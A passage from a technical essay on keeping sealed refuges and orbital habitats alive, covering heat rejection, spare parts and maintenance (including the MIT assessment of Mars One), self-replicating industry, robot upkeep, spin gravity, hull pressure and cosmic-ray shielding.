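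The Navy faced the same problem as with the spherical cavity, which is that the ground absorbs heat more slowly over time. In Garg's example, a plate buried in soil and kept about 19 °C warmer than its surroundings loses heat 60 times more slowly after five months than after one hour. Heating can also damage the rock. Garg cites an Army field test of a rock heat sink that ended in severe structural failures from thermal stress and moisture.

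### Pipes, groundwater, seawater and ice

Baum and colleagues propose networks of pipes to spread the heat through more rock. A reactor with a steam plant would produce about 35 megawatts of heat to supply 11.8 megawatts of electricity. That would warm a cubic kilometre of rock by 20 °C in about 44 years. Reaching all of that rock with boreholes 30 metres apart would take about 1,100 kilometres of drilling. The heat would then take thousands of years to leave the rock. NREL, a US government laboratory, modelled a system in Alaska that uses this slow heat loss to store a coal plant's waste heat underground in summer and heat buildings with it in winter. A network of pipes could therefore support a refuge for a few decades, but a permanent refuge would need continued drilling.

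Running groundwater is better because it carries the heat away. Removing 35 megawatts of heat would take about 850 litres of water a second if the water warmed by 10 °C. Few underground sites have that much flow, and Garg points out that using an aquifer requires detailed geological study of each site. Mining or pumping elsewhere could also stop the flow.

An undersea refuge would have all the cooling water it needed. Jebari compares an underground refuge with a missile submarine but leaves out this advantage. The submarine's reactor can run for years in a small hull because cold water surrounds it, while the same reactor in dry rock would soon overheat.

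Baum and colleagues also suggest building in ice, which absorbs a lot of heat as it melts. Giving off 35 megawatts of heat, the habitat would melt 3.3 million tonnes of ice a year, and a cubic kilometre would last about 275 years. But the cavity would keep growing, and ice slowly flows under its own weight, so the structure would have to allow for moving walls. A glacier might also disappear if the surface warmed by 10 °C, though the thickest parts of Antarctica would last much longer.

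### When the surface gets hotter

The fraction of a lasting surface warming that reaches an underground refuge at a depth z after a time t is

erfc(z ÷ 2√(αt))

where erfc, the complementary error function, falls from 1 at the surface towards 0 at great depth. For a sudden, permanent warming of 10 °C, the rock would warm as follows:

| Depth | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
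|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 6.9 °C | 9.0 °C | 9.7 °C |
| 50 metres | 0.5 °C | 5.3 °C | 8.4 °C |
| 100 metres | Almost nothing | 2.1 °C | 6.9 °C |
| 500 metres | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | 0.5 °C |

This assumes that heat moves only by conduction. Groundwater seeping downwards could carry it faster.

Digging deeper gives limited relief from the heat because the Earth gets hotter with depth. Garg puts the increase at about 1 °F per 60 feet, or 3 °C per 100 metres. At 500 metres, the rock is about 15 °C warmer than near the surface, which is worse than the warming the residents were trying to avoid. When this gradient is combined with that warming, the coolest depth after a century is around 120 metres, about 5 °C warmer than the ground near the surface used to be. After 1,000 years, no depth is noticeably cooler than the surface. Deep mines already have this problem, and MIRARCO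 (2023), a Canadian mining research organization, reports that they often need costly refrigeration for their air.

A refuge could still send its heat up to the surface, which is the first option in Baum and colleagues' summary of their paper. If the surface is hotter than the refuge, this takes a heat pump, which works like a refrigerator. The least power it can use is

power = heat moved × (hot temperature − cold temperature) ÷ cold temperature

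with temperatures in kelvins. Real machines need about twice this. Suppose the habitat collects 11.8 megawatts of heat in water at 27 °C, and the hot end of the pump runs 10 °C above the outdoor air. The pump would use about 1.0 megawatt if the air were at 30 °C, 2.6 megawatts at 50 °C and 5.7 megawatts at 90 °C. The reactor's own waste heat is hot enough to leave without a pump.

Even a badly overheated surface would therefore add only moderately to the refuge's power demand. Damage to the cooling equipment outside is a greater danger. If the cooling air warms by less than 10 °C, removing 11.8 megawatts of heat takes more than 1,000 cubic metres of air a second, a hundred times the ordinary ventilation for 1,000 people. The fans and heat exchangers would be large and exposed, and the warm air would make the refuge easier to find. Relying on this equipment would also make the refuge dependent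 on the surface, so it would no longer meet Baum and colleagues' own gold standard.

### Radiators in space

An orbital habitat has no air, rock or water around it to carry heat away, so like the Earth it must radiate its heat to space. The same fourth-power rule applies, and a radiator facing empty space gives off

heat per square metre = εσT⁴

where σ is a physical constant, T is the radiator's temperature in kelvins and ε, the emissivity, is how well its surface radiates compared with a perfect black one. At 27 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre gets rid of 413 watts. The wall of the underground cavity manages 1.2.

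Turyshev calculates that the habitat would need 47,300 square metres of emitting surface to reject the 19.5 megawatts of heat from its electricity. The reactor's other 76 megawatts, which are waste heat, would need only 8,340 square metres because the reactor's radiators run at 377 °C. The total is about 56 square metres per person. Flat panels that radiate from both sides would need half that area, as long as neither side faced the Sun or the habitat. A solar-powered habitat would not need the reactor's radiators.

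On Mars, the warm ground and infrared radiation from the sky return some heat to the radiators. In the warmer of Turyshev's two Martian cases, each person needs about 92 square metres of radiator panels. The panels would weigh between 0.46 and 0.92 tonnes per person, a small part of the 30 tonnes of equipment each resident already has. Capturing most of the factories' heat at 177 °C, before it mixed with the cooler water from the living space, would cut the total area by 24%.

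Radiators have to be outside, where dust or small meteoroids can damage them. If dust or ageing lowered their emissivity from 0.9 to 0.7, the habitat would need 29% more radiator area to get rid of the same heat. Its builders should therefore install spare panels from the start.

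## Repairing and replacing everything the habitat depends on

A sealed habitat can recover nearly all its water and oxygen and still fail, because its recycling machines wear out. Its upkeep therefore requires a steady supply of new equipment, along with energy, parts, materials and work. Turyshev's habitat for 1,000 residents needs about 1,800 tonnes of new equipment a year, eight times the dry weight of the food they eat.

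### The space station's repair record

The International Space Station has the longest record of keeping life-support machines running in space. Its designers put pumps, valves and processors into boxes that astronauts can replace. According to *ISS: On-Board ECLSS Maintenance Activities and Launch Logistics* (2006), crews in the early years routinely replaced used-up items, but replaced other boxes only after they failed or deteriorated.

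Replacing a failed machine doesn't help if the spare has the same weakness. Popular Science's *MIT Students Claim Astronauts Will Starve On ‘Mars One’ Mission* describes a recycler that recovered 90% of the water from urine in NASA's laboratories but broke down on the space station. Astronauts lose bone in weightlessness, and the extra calcium in their urine formed deposits that clogged the machine and would have clogged an identical spare. NASA eventually changed the acid it used to treat the urine, which required chemists and a new supply of chemicals.

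NASA has estimated that the International Space Station receives more than 3 tonnes of spare parts a year, with another 13 tonnes stored aboard and nearly 18 tonnes ready on the ground. For a crew of six or seven, that is about half a tonne of parts per person a year and roughly 5 tonnes per person in reserve. When only three people lived on the station, in the early 2000s, running and maintaining it took the equivalent of two and a half crew members' time. *A Historical Review of Logistics Mass and Crew Time Demands for ISS* explains that NASA now uses the station's records to plan for longer gaps between deliveries.

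The reserve has to be large because nobody knows which parts will fail. Turyshev gives the example of 20 identical machines that each fail once in 30 years on average. Over five years the crew should expect 3.3 failures, but they need eight spares to be 99% sure of not running out. They would need more if they were unsure of the failure rate. *International Space Station Operational Experience and Its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability* (Owens and de Weck, 2018) found that better failure data from the station had cut the estimated mass of spares for a 1,200-day Mars mission by 3.9 to 6.0 tonnes.

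A large habitat can keep a proportionally smaller margin of extra spares if it uses standard parts. With 2,000 identical machines, the residents should expect 333 failures in five years and would need about 377 spares, only 13% more than the expected number of failures.

### The Mars One analysis

In 2012 a Dutch non-profit project called Mars One announced that it would send four people to Mars on a one-way trip, then four more every 26 months, using only existing technology. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated the plan, fixed what failed while trying to stay within Mars One's constraints, and simulated it again. After four rounds they concluded that the plan was not feasible (Do, Owens and colleagues, 2015, *An independent assessment of the technical feasibility of the Mars One mission*).

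MIT News' *Mars One (and done?)* describes the first version of the analysis, from 2014. The team based the settlers' daily routine on space station schedules and estimated that each settler would need 3,040 kilocalories a day. Growing that much food for four people would take about 200 square metres of crops, but Mars One had allowed 50. The larger area is 50 square metres per person, the same as in Turyshev's habitat.

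Growing all this food in the living quarters caused the plan's best-known failure. The settlers would consume about as much oxygen as the crops release in making food, but crops also release oxygen as they grow stalks and roots that nobody eats. In the simulation, this surplus pushed oxygen above the fire-safety limit, and the habitat added nitrogen to dilute it until its tanks were empty. With nothing left to replace leaking air, the habitat lost pressure, and the first settler suffocated after about 68 days.

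The settlers could solve this problem by growing the crops in a separate greenhouse, removing the extra oxygen with a machine, or burning the plant waste, which would use up much of the surplus. The team also considered extracting nitrogen from the Martian air but found that the equipment would be too large. Turyshev's nitrogen plant is more practical because it only has to replace small losses, mostly from leaks and airlocks.

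Spare parts were a harder problem. The MIT team took failure rates from NASA's repair logs for the International Space Station. Settlers on Mars who needed a new part would have to wait for a launch opportunity, which comes every 26 months, and then another 180 days for the part to arrive. Each new crew would bring more equipment and nobody would go home, so the number of machines to maintain would keep growing. Over 130 months, spares would make up 62% of the mass brought from Earth, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *MIT Analysis Paints Bleak Outcome for Mars One Concept* (2014). In the updated analysis, by the time the fifth crew left, launching only part of the required equipment and spares would cost about half of NASA's annual budget.

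Mars One's chief executive, Bas Lansdorp, rejected the findings. In Universe Today's *Mars One Dustup*, he said the team had analysed a completely different mission by assuming space station technology. He told Popular Science that oxygen removal was well understood on Earth. Mars One had also hired Paragon, a life-support company, to study its habitat. HobbySpace's *Paragon Space Dev Corp releases study of Mars One habitat life support* reports that the study found it feasible to sustain a crew. But Lansdorp had no solution for the spare parts and agreed that the major challenge was "keeping everything up and running". He suggested that, if necessary, the first crew could use supplies sent ahead for the second, which would leave the second crew short.

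In *Comments on the MIT Assessment of the Mars One Plan* (2015), Jones, a NASA engineer, agrees with Lansdorp that life-support machines designed for weightlessness are unsuitable for Martian gravity. But new machines usually break down more often at first, so a new design would not justify packing fewer spares. Jones also complains that the MIT team's main results, including the large mass of spares, were already well known. The company behind Mars One went bankrupt in 2019 without launching anything.

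### Replacing the equipment of 1,000 people

Turyshev divides his habitat's 30,000 tonnes of equipment into six groups and assumes a working life for each. Dividing the mass by the lifetime gives the amount the residents must replace each year:

| Equipment | Mass (tonnes) | Assumed life (years) | Replacement (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, vehicles, tools and measuring instruments | 15,000 | 20 | 750 |
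| Life support, chemistry and medicine | 3,000 | 10 | 300 |
| Farm equipment | 3,000 | 20 | 150 |
| Power | 3,000 | 20 | 150 |
| Pressure modules and frames | 4,000 | 50 | 80 |
| Cooling | 2,000 | 25 | 80 |
| Total | 30,000 | | 1,510 |

Population growth of 1% a year adds 300 tonnes, which brings the annual total to 1,810 tonnes, or about 1.8 tonnes per resident. The residents would have to make or import five tonnes of finished equipment every day. The total depends on assumed equipment lifetimes. With the longest lifetimes Turyshev considers, it falls to 1.2 tonnes per resident, and with the shortest it rises to 3.3.

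Factories, vehicles and tools account for half of the replacement mass, so making them last longer would help most. Doubling their lifetime would save 375 tonnes a year, compared with 40 tonnes for the pressure modules. Life-support equipment wears out fastest. If all manufacturing and deliveries stopped, and a tenth of the remaining life-support equipment failed permanently each year, about 35% would be left after ten years.

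Wear also limits how large a habitat can grow:

largest equipment stock = yearly production ÷ share that wears out each year

About 5% of the equipment wears out each year, so a supply of 1,000 tonnes a year could never maintain more than 19,900 tonnes, enough for about 660 people. At 3,000 tonnes a year, a settlement that started with 3,000 tonnes would reach the full 30,000 in 13 years, compared with nine if nothing wore out.

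A sealed refuge can keep its worn-out machines and reuse their material. In one of Turyshev's examples, 20% of the material that goes into a workshop becomes scrap or rejected parts. The workshop reuses 90% of that and recovers 81% of the material in worn-out equipment. It still needs 215 grams of new material for each kilogram it produces. At that rate, replacing the habitat's equipment would take about 325 tonnes of new material a year, even with no population growth. Much of the lost material would still be in the building as impure metal and degraded plastic, but recovering it would take a refinery and more energy.

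### Why a bigger tank can't make up for a slow plant

A machine that breaks down regularly has to work faster than normal between breakdowns. Turyshev considers a water plant that stops for ten days, with a new stoppage starting every 35 days. The residents produce 4 tonnes of wastewater a day, so 40 tonnes build up during each stoppage. The plant then has 25 days to clean those 40 tonnes and the 100 tonnes that arrive in the meantime. It must therefore process 5.6 tonnes a day, or 1.4 times the inflow:

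minimum capacity = inflow × days between the starts of stoppages ÷ days running

If the plant's capacity were only 1.25 times the inflow, it would clear 25 of the 40 tonnes before the next stoppage. The backlog would grow by 15 tonnes each time, and a 200-tonne tank would overflow after about 13 months. A tank twice as big would overflow after 29 months. At 1.5 times the inflow, the plant would clear the backlog five days before the next stoppage. The residents would also need a reserve of 40 tonnes of clean water for each stoppage, which the plant would have to refill before the next one.

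Faster repairs reduce the capacity needed. If each stoppage lasted five days instead of ten, a capacity of 1.17 times the inflow would be enough. Repair time also matters when there is a backup machine. Suppose a habitat has two machines, either of which can do the job, and each fails at random about once in ten years. Both will be down together about once in 2,600 years if repairs take a week, and about once in 18,000 years if they take a day. These figures leave out anything that could disable both machines at once.

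### Parts that are hard to make in small numbers

Frames, tanks and pipes account for much of a habitat's weight, and a workshop with furnaces and machine tools could make them. Some of the lightest parts, such as computer chips, are much harder to make. A modern chip factory costs more than $10 billion and makes chips in enormous numbers, while 1,000 people might need a few thousand a year. The factory can't shrink in proportion, because even a small batch requires very pure chemicals, clean rooms and machines that print microscopic patterns.

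Chips are easy to store because they weigh only about a gram each, so a million of them weigh one tonne. Some other circuit board components, such as certain capacitors, deteriorate in storage. So does nitrile rubber, a common material for seals, which aerospace guidelines limit to about 15 years of storage. Making new rubber requires a chemical plant. Impurities can ruin catalysts, as happened in the station's Sabatier reactor, and recovering the metal from a ruined catalyst requires further chemical processing.

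Sensors drift, so residents need reliable reference samples to check them. Medical instruments have further requirements. Turyshev describes a portable blood analyser on the station that needs regular software updates, an access code and refrigerated cartridges with a shelf life of six months. If a Mars settlement missed one delivery and had to wait 52 months for the next, fresh cartridges would cover only 12% of the wait.

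Medicines also expire. Turyshev reports that the station's 2023 medicine list contained 106 drugs, 91 of which had shelf-life records. For 54 of those, even the longest labelled shelf life was three years or less. But drugs can remain usable after their expiry date. When a US military programme retested stockpiled medicines, it extended the expiry dates of 88% of the batches by at least a year, with an average extension of five and a half years. That would help a temporary refuge, but a permanent one would need to make its own drugs. Microbes can produce some, including penicillin and insulin, though the refuge would have to purify and test them.

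Testing matters for machine parts too. If 2% of a workshop's parts have a dangerous flaw and inspectors catch 99% of the flawed ones, Turyshev calculates that a batch of 1,000 approved parts would have a 19% chance of containing at least one flawed part. Keeping that chance below 1% would require catching about 99.95% of the flawed parts.

### How much industry a refuge needs

A workshop that can make replacements greatly reduces the number of spares a habitat has to store. In the earlier example of 20 machines, the crew needed eight spares to last five years, but one would be enough if they could make a replacement in about five weeks. But the workshop needs tools, materials and spare parts, and the factories that supply those need supplies of their own.

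Engineers have explored how small a manufacturing chain could be by designing factories that copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 1970s proposal for a lunar base weighing less than 1,000 tons that 25 people would set up and 10 would maintain. Related studies assumed that Earth would supply about 3,000 tons of equipment before industry in space began making some of its own components.

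In 1980, participants in a NASA summer study proposed a 100-ton automated factory on the Moon that could build a copy of itself in a year. They thought it could make 90–96% of its own mass. The other 4–10%, which included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth. If the same share applied to Turyshev's habitat, it would need 60 to 150 tonnes of outside parts a year while its population stayed constant. A century's supply would weigh a fifth to a half as much as all the habitat's equipment. If the residents could make 99% of their equipment by weight, they would need only 15 tonnes of parts a year, or about 1,500 tonnes for a century. Storing that much is plausible, as long as the parts don't deteriorate.

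Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) are more optimistic, estimating in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* that as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could start an industry that eventually expands without help from Earth. Its robots would be operated remotely by people at first and later work by themselves. Their plan relies on imported electronics until the industry can make its own.

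Turyshev recalculated the output of Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines, which weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes eight 3D printers. At the planned speed, it would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year, more than three times its own weight. He then used the slower printing speed and shorter operating hours that they had also considered, and assumed that a fifth of the parts would fail inspection. Output fell to 2.2 tonnes a year, less than a third of the machines' weight. The projected rapid growth therefore depends heavily on how fast the printers work and how many hours they run.

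Existing machines can copy only part of themselves. *Are self replicating machines feasible* gives the example of RepRap, a 3D printer that prints its own plastic components. The paper treats printing motors and electronics as the missing step and concludes that self-replicating machines are within reach. Even a machine that could print those parts would need someone to supply it with pure enough materials.

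A factory can also make every finished product and still depend on imports. Turyshev describes a plant that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year but needs 16 tonnes of imported materials and replacement parts. He warns that a factory making 99% of its output by weight from local sources can still depend completely on the last 1%.

A permanent refuge would therefore need small versions of many industries, including metal refining, chemicals, glass, machine tools and medicines. It would also need either a large stock of electronics or someone outside to supply them. Simpler designs would shorten this list. The MIT team suggested redesigning a Mars settlement so that existing 3D printers could make its parts, and a refuge could use larger, slower chips wherever they were good enough. Human-friendly AIs could probably spare 15 tonnes of parts a year, but the refuge would last only as long as the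 deliveries continued.

### What robots run by AI would change

A small population has few workers to spare for repairs. Turyshev calculates that covering one job around the clock takes nearly five people. If 600 of a habitat's 1,000 residents worked full time, they could cover about 120 such jobs, including those on the farm and in the clinic, power plant and factories.

Robots already do some of this work. Operators on the ground use a Canadian robot called Dextre to replace batteries and other equipment outside the space station. In 2025 a spacecraft called MEV-1 finished five years of steering another company's satellite and moved on to a second one. A more capable robotic servicing vehicle launched in July 2026 but has yet to demonstrate a repair. That month the European Space Agency reported retrieving the fourth metal sample from a 180-kilogram 3D printer on the station. These machines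 perform narrow tasks, mostly on equipment that suits them. Partly because of technical problems, NASA cancelled a mission to service a satellite that wasn't designed to be repaired. A refuge's builders could avoid that difficulty by making every part easy for a robot to reach and remove.

Factory work gives some idea of how robots themselves wear out. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW car plant. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, broke down more than any other part. On Earth, a technician can replace it. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) points out that much AI research assumes easy access for maintenance and frequent human oversight, which space missions lack.

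Human oversight can use up the labour that robots save. If each of 100 robots needed half an hour of help a day, the residents would spend 50 hours a day helping them, or about ten full-time jobs. Cutting the help to five minutes per robot would reduce this to fewer than two jobs. AIs that can run whole economies would presumably need even less help, and could design simpler parts and plan repairs.

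They would still need materials and energy. Turyshev gives an example in which faster diagnosis shortens a repair from 18 hours to 11. If the crew also had to wait 30 days for a part, the same improvement would shorten the repair only from 738 hours to 731. Better control of manufacturing could save some energy. Raising the share of usable products from 80% to 95% would cut the power needed to make equipment, 7.75 megawatts, by about 16%. But robots contain motors, bearings, sensors and chips, so a larger robot workforce would increase demand for the parts that are hardest to make in a refuge.

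Robots can repair one another, but a shared fault could stop them all. Turyshev considers two robots that each break down once in five years on average. Cutting repair time from two days to six hours reduces the chance that both will be out of action together to an eighth. But if a software error or some other shared fault also disables both about once in 1,000 years, the same faster repair reduces the overall risk by only about a quarter. Using robots with different designs and software would make shared faults less likely, but the refuge would then have to stock or make a wider range of spare parts.

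## Building orbital habitats with shielding and artificial gravity

Even with robots to repair everything, an orbital habitat would need a pressure hull, spin, a shield and a stockpile to replace what Earth provides. Earth's gravity holds the air down without a strong wall around it, and gives people the weight that keeps their bones and muscles healthy. About 10 tonnes of air above each square metre of ground absorb most of the radiation from space. When people run short of water, metal or nitrogen, they can look for more in the ground.

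The physicist Gerard O'Neill made orbital habitats a subject of serious study. According to *After Skylab, 1973-1991*, in 1969 he asked his first-year students at Princeton whether a growing technological civilization belongs on the surface of a planet, and they decided that it doesn't. He later proposed rotating colonies in free space. In 1975 NASA co-sponsored a ten-week summer study of the idea, in which 19 professors and a few students and volunteers designed a colony for 10,000 people. *Space Settlements* (Johnson and Holbrow, 1977) published the design, now known as the Stanford torus.

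### Weight from spinning

In a spinning habitat, the floor is the inside of the outer wall. People's bodies tend to carry on in a straight line, and the floor keeps pushing them towards the centre, which feels like standing on the ground. Anything moving at speed v round a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v² ÷ r. If the habitat turns through ω radians a second, its rim moves at ωr, so

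acceleration = (ωr)² ÷ r = ω²r

Two turns a minute is 0.2094 radians a second. To match Earth's gravity of 9.81 metres per second squared, the radius must be

r = 9.81 ÷ 0.2094² = 224 metres

Doubling the spin rate cuts the radius to a quarter, but it makes the habitat feel less like Earth:

| Turns per minute | Radius (metres) | Speed of the rim (metres per second) | Drop in gravity from feet to head | Sideways push when moving at 1 metre per second |
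|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 894 | 94 | 0.2% | 2% of body weight |
| 2 | 224 | 47 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 4 | 56 | 23 | 3% | 9% |
| 6 | 25 | 16 | 7% | 13% |

The sideways push is the Coriolis effect, which acts on anything that moves within a rotating space. *Human Needs in Space*, a chapter of the summer study's report, calculates that someone who jumped 55 centimetres high in the torus would land about 5 centimetres to one side. Turning the head is worse because it disturbs the balance organs in the inner ear and can cause motion sickness.

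A habitat can rotate in a wide circle without being a huge building. Turyshev considers two 100-tonne modules at opposite ends of a structure, each 224 metres from the centre. The members holding them would weigh only about 1.8 tonnes, not counting joints or a safety margin. Getting the modules up to speed would take 61 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car's battery holds, and in free space they would then need very little power to keep turning.

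### How fast people can spin

Most of the evidence on how well people tolerate rotation comes from rotating rooms on Earth. *Space Settlement Population Rotation Tolerance* (Globus and Hall, 2017) reviews these experiments. In a 1960 study, Ashton Graybiel's team at a US Navy laboratory kept volunteers in a room 4.6 metres wide for two days at each of five speeds. The volunteers had very mild symptoms at 1.7 turns a minute and mild symptoms at 3.8, where they adapted within a day. They found 5.4 turns a minute highly stressful, though most adapted in a day or so, and at 10 they couldn't complete all their tasks. One deaf volunteer, whose inner ear no longer sensed gravity, didn't feel sick at any speed.

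Later experiments lasted longer. North American Rockwell rotated four people at 4 turns a minute for a week in a facility with a radius of 22 metres. Two did worse than usual on tests for the first two days, but otherwise all four did well. Four military flight trainees spent 12 days at 10 turns a minute in Graybiel's room. They were nauseous for a few days, and none had fully adapted by the end.

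Globus and Hall conclude that residents should have no trouble at 4 turns a minute and probably none at 6. They argue that the experiments overstate the problem, since the rooms were far smaller than any settlement and Earth's gravity added to the confusion. Eight astronauts on the Skylab space station felt much less nausea in a rotating chair in orbit than in the same tests on the ground. But the experiments had few volunteers, all of them adults, the researchers often chose people who resist motion sickness, and nobody has spent even a month at these speeds. Turyshev treats 2 to 4 turns a minute as a credible range for experiments, with lifelong comfort and child development still untested. The summer study chose 1 turn a minute, partly because many of its colonists would commute between the spinning home and weightless workplaces.

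Globus and Hall calculate that spinning a settlement at 4 rotations per minute instead of 2 would make it 16 to 64 times lighter, assuming it is a sphere as wide as its circle of rotation. Modules on a long truss save little mass by spinning faster, so a refuge for families built that way might as well start at 2 rotations per minute.

### Holding the pressure

Air at normal pressure pushes outward on each square metre of hull with the weight of about 10 tonnes. The steel needed for a cylindrical hull is

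steel per cubic metre of air = 2 × density of steel × pressure ÷ safe stress

Turyshev assumes a steel density of 7,800 kilograms per cubic metre, a pressure of 100 kilopascals and a safe stress of 200 megapascals, which gives 7.8 kilograms of steel per cubic metre of air. This figure doesn't depend on the cylinder's radius, because a wider cylinder needs a thicker wall but has less wall area for each cubic metre of air. The 350,000 cubic metres of air in his habitat's living space and farm would need about 2,700 tonnes of steel, not counting end walls, joints and floors. That fits within the 4,000 tonnes he sets aside for pressure modules and frames.

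Enclosing unused space wastes steel. A single cylinder 500 metres long with a radius of 224 metres would hold 225 times as much air as the habitat needs, and it would need 615,000 tonnes of steel just to withstand the air pressure.

The torus's designers saved weight by halving the air pressure. They kept the amount of oxygen near normal and removed most of the nitrogen. This makes oxygen a larger share of the air, and Turyshev warns that air with enough oxygen to breathe does not necessarily carry the same fire risk as normal air. At 56 kilopascals, for instance, oxygen would make up 38% of the air instead of 21%.

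### Why thin shields can fail

Solar storms produce one of the two kinds of radiation that threaten people beyond Earth's magnetic field. These storms are bursts of protons that usually peak for several hours, and moderate shielding stops most of the protons. Turyshev cites a simulation of the August 1972 storm in which 200 kilograms of lunar soil per square metre cut the dose to the blood-forming organs of a person on the Moon by a factor of 37. Everyone in a habitat could wait out a storm in a small shelter.

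Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly protons, that arrive constantly from every direction, many at close to the speed of light. When one hits a nucleus in a shield, the collision produces a shower of secondary particles that can do more damage than the original. A thin shield can therefore increase the radiation dose. In one simulation of the surface of Mars, 0.28 tonnes of cover per square metre raised the yearly dose from 232 to 295 millisieverts, a unit that weights radiation by its biological effect. Americans receive about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

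Engineers measure a shield by its areal density, the mass over each unit of area. Globus and Strout (2016), in *Orbital Space Settlement Radiation Shielding*, used NASA software to calculate yearly doses in deep space, in millisieverts:

| Tonnes of shielding per square metre | Polyethylene | Water | Lunar soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 200 | 281 |
| 3 | 91 | 101 | 240 |
| 5 | 35 | 43 | 149 |
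| 7 | 12 | 16 | 77 |
| 10 | not calculated | not calculated | 23 |
| 11 | not calculated | not calculated | 14.5 |

Polyethylene and water work better because they contain a lot of hydrogen. Hydrogen's electrons slow the cosmic rays, and its nuclei are too small to shatter.

### Shielding for people born in orbit

Globus and Strout set a radiation limit of 20 millisieverts a year, which matches international guidelines for radiation workers. To meet it, a deep-space habitat needs shielding of 10 to 11 tonnes of lunar soil per square metre, or 6 to 7 tonnes of water. They also propose a separate limit for pregnancy, an absorbed dose of 5 milligrays over nine months, which the same shielding meets.

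They set no special limit for children, although they cite a United Nations estimate that, for a child, the lifetime cancer risk from a given dose may be two or three times the usual risk. A resident who received 20 millisieverts every year from birth would reach NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, at age 30. The comparison is rough because NASA calculates dose differently and because astronauts, unlike people born in a habitat, choose the risk as adults. Researchers know little about the effects of decades of low-level cosmic rays, since most human evidence comes from short exposures to other radiation, such as the atomic bombings and medical X-rays.

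A stricter limit would not require much more shielding. In the table, the eleventh tonne of lunar soil cuts the dose by more than a third. If each further tonne did the same, about 13 tonnes, 30% more than the 20-millisievert limit requires, would bring the dose down to 5 millisieverts a year. About 9 tonnes of water would also be enough.

For the 1,000-person habitat, splitting the living space between two spheres gives about 13,000 square metres of hull, which would need at least 170,000 tonnes of lunar soil, nearly six times the weight of all the habitat's equipment. Shielding the farm as well would more than double the shielding mass. *Shielded dumbbell L5 settlement* (2020), a design for 200 people in two linked spheres, avoids this by leaving the greenhouses outside the thick shield and using robots to tend them. Even so, shielding makes up 97% of the settlement's mass.

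A water shield could also serve as a water reserve. At 9 tonnes per square metre, it would hold nearly 120,000 tonnes. Residents would lose 29 tonnes a year from wastewater, and replacing that from the shield would use less than 3% of it in a century. They could not draw on it freely, however, because removing water would reduce their protection.

### The Stanford torus

The torus is a tube 130 metres across, bent into a wheel about 1,800 metres wide that turns once a minute. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), notes that the torus spins more slowly than O'Neill's first model. *A Tour of the Colony*, another chapter of the summer study's report, describes homes and farms around the rim and six spokes leading to a hub where spacecraft dock. A mirror above the wheel sends sunlight through windows that cover a third of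 the tube.

The torus's shield weighs 9.9 million tonnes, compared with 156,000 tonnes for the aluminium shell, 48,000 for the windows and 530,000 for everything inside, including soil and buildings. The shield makes up about 93% of the total, or nearly 1,000 tonnes per resident. The designers therefore put the colony at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit equally far from Earth and the Moon, because bringing lunar soil there takes much less energy than bringing material from Earth. The Moon has little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen, so these still had to come from Earth, and the torus would have depended on Earth even as a refuge.

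Its shield was also too thin. The designers wanted to limit radiation to 5 millisieverts a year and thought 4.5 tonnes of lunar soil per square metre would be enough. Residents would receive about 170 millisieverts a year by Globus and Strout's figures. Their model places a person at the centre of a sphere, where every ray takes the shortest path through the shield. In a real habitat, many rays would cross at a slant and pass through more material, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

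The shield does not spin with the wheel, because a spinning shield would need a much stronger structure to hold its weight. The wheel would move past the shield at about 100 metres a second, with a gap of a metre and a half. The MIT team worried that a repair crew would have to reach a cracked hull plate with the shield rushing past 5 metres away. It considered packing 5 tonnes of lunar soil per square metre into compartments in the hull, so that the shield would spin too.

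A spinning shield of 10 tonnes per square metre presses outward about as hard as normal air pressure, so the hull would need to be roughly twice as strong as one that only holds air. Hanging shielded modules from a truss needs less structural material. Scaling Turyshev's two-module example up to a 200,000-tonne habitat gives structural members weighing about 1,800 tonnes.

### Low orbit above the equator

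Globus and Strout recommend avoiding the need for a shield by placing habitats in a low orbit directly above the equator, where Earth blocks part of the sky and its magnetic field turns away most cosmic rays. They calculate a dose of 17.7 millisieverts a year at an altitude of 500 kilometres with no shielding. Meeting the pregnancy limit would take only 10 kilograms of polyethylene per square metre, and an ordinary hull provides more than that. In *A radically easier path to space settlement*, Globus estimates that a cylinder 100 metres wide could weigh about 8,500 tonnes in this orbit, hundreds of times less than one beyond the magnetic field.

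The safe region is narrow. If the orbit tilts 15 degrees from the equator, the unshielded dose rises to 148 millisieverts. With a tonne of polyethylene shielding per square metre, the dose rises from 14 millisieverts at 600 kilometres to 425 at 1,000. Radiation from severe solar storms could still get through on rare occasions, and Globus and Strout suggest that residents wait out these storms in a swimming pool built around the habitat's axis.

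The saving would be smaller for a permanent refuge. The 1,000 residents of Turyshev's habitat need 30,000 tonnes of equipment wherever they live, including factories to make replacement parts. Low orbit would cut the habitat's mass from about 200,000 tonnes to 30,000, a reduction by a factor of nearly seven.

A habitat in low orbit also depends on Earth. *Space Settlement An Easier Way* lists cheap transport, a return home within hours and the possibility of evacuation among the advantages of low orbit. These lose their value if the surface is unliveable. Earth's magnetic field would still protect the residents from some radiation, but they would have no soil or ice nearby and could not move to a higher orbit without a shield.

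Thin air at that height also slows the habitat down. Kalpana One, a design for about 3,000 people, would use 18.7 tonnes of propellant a year to stay at 500 kilometres. An abandoned settlement would take roughly two centuries to fall. Supplying parts is a greater difficulty. Turyshev's habitat might need 60 to 150 tonnes of outside parts each year, and every replacement would have to come from Earth or the Moon.

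A habitat meant for long-term independence might be better placed beside an asteroid. Many asteroids are rich in water and carbon compounds, so one could supply both the habitat's shielding and its stockpile.

### Debris and leaks

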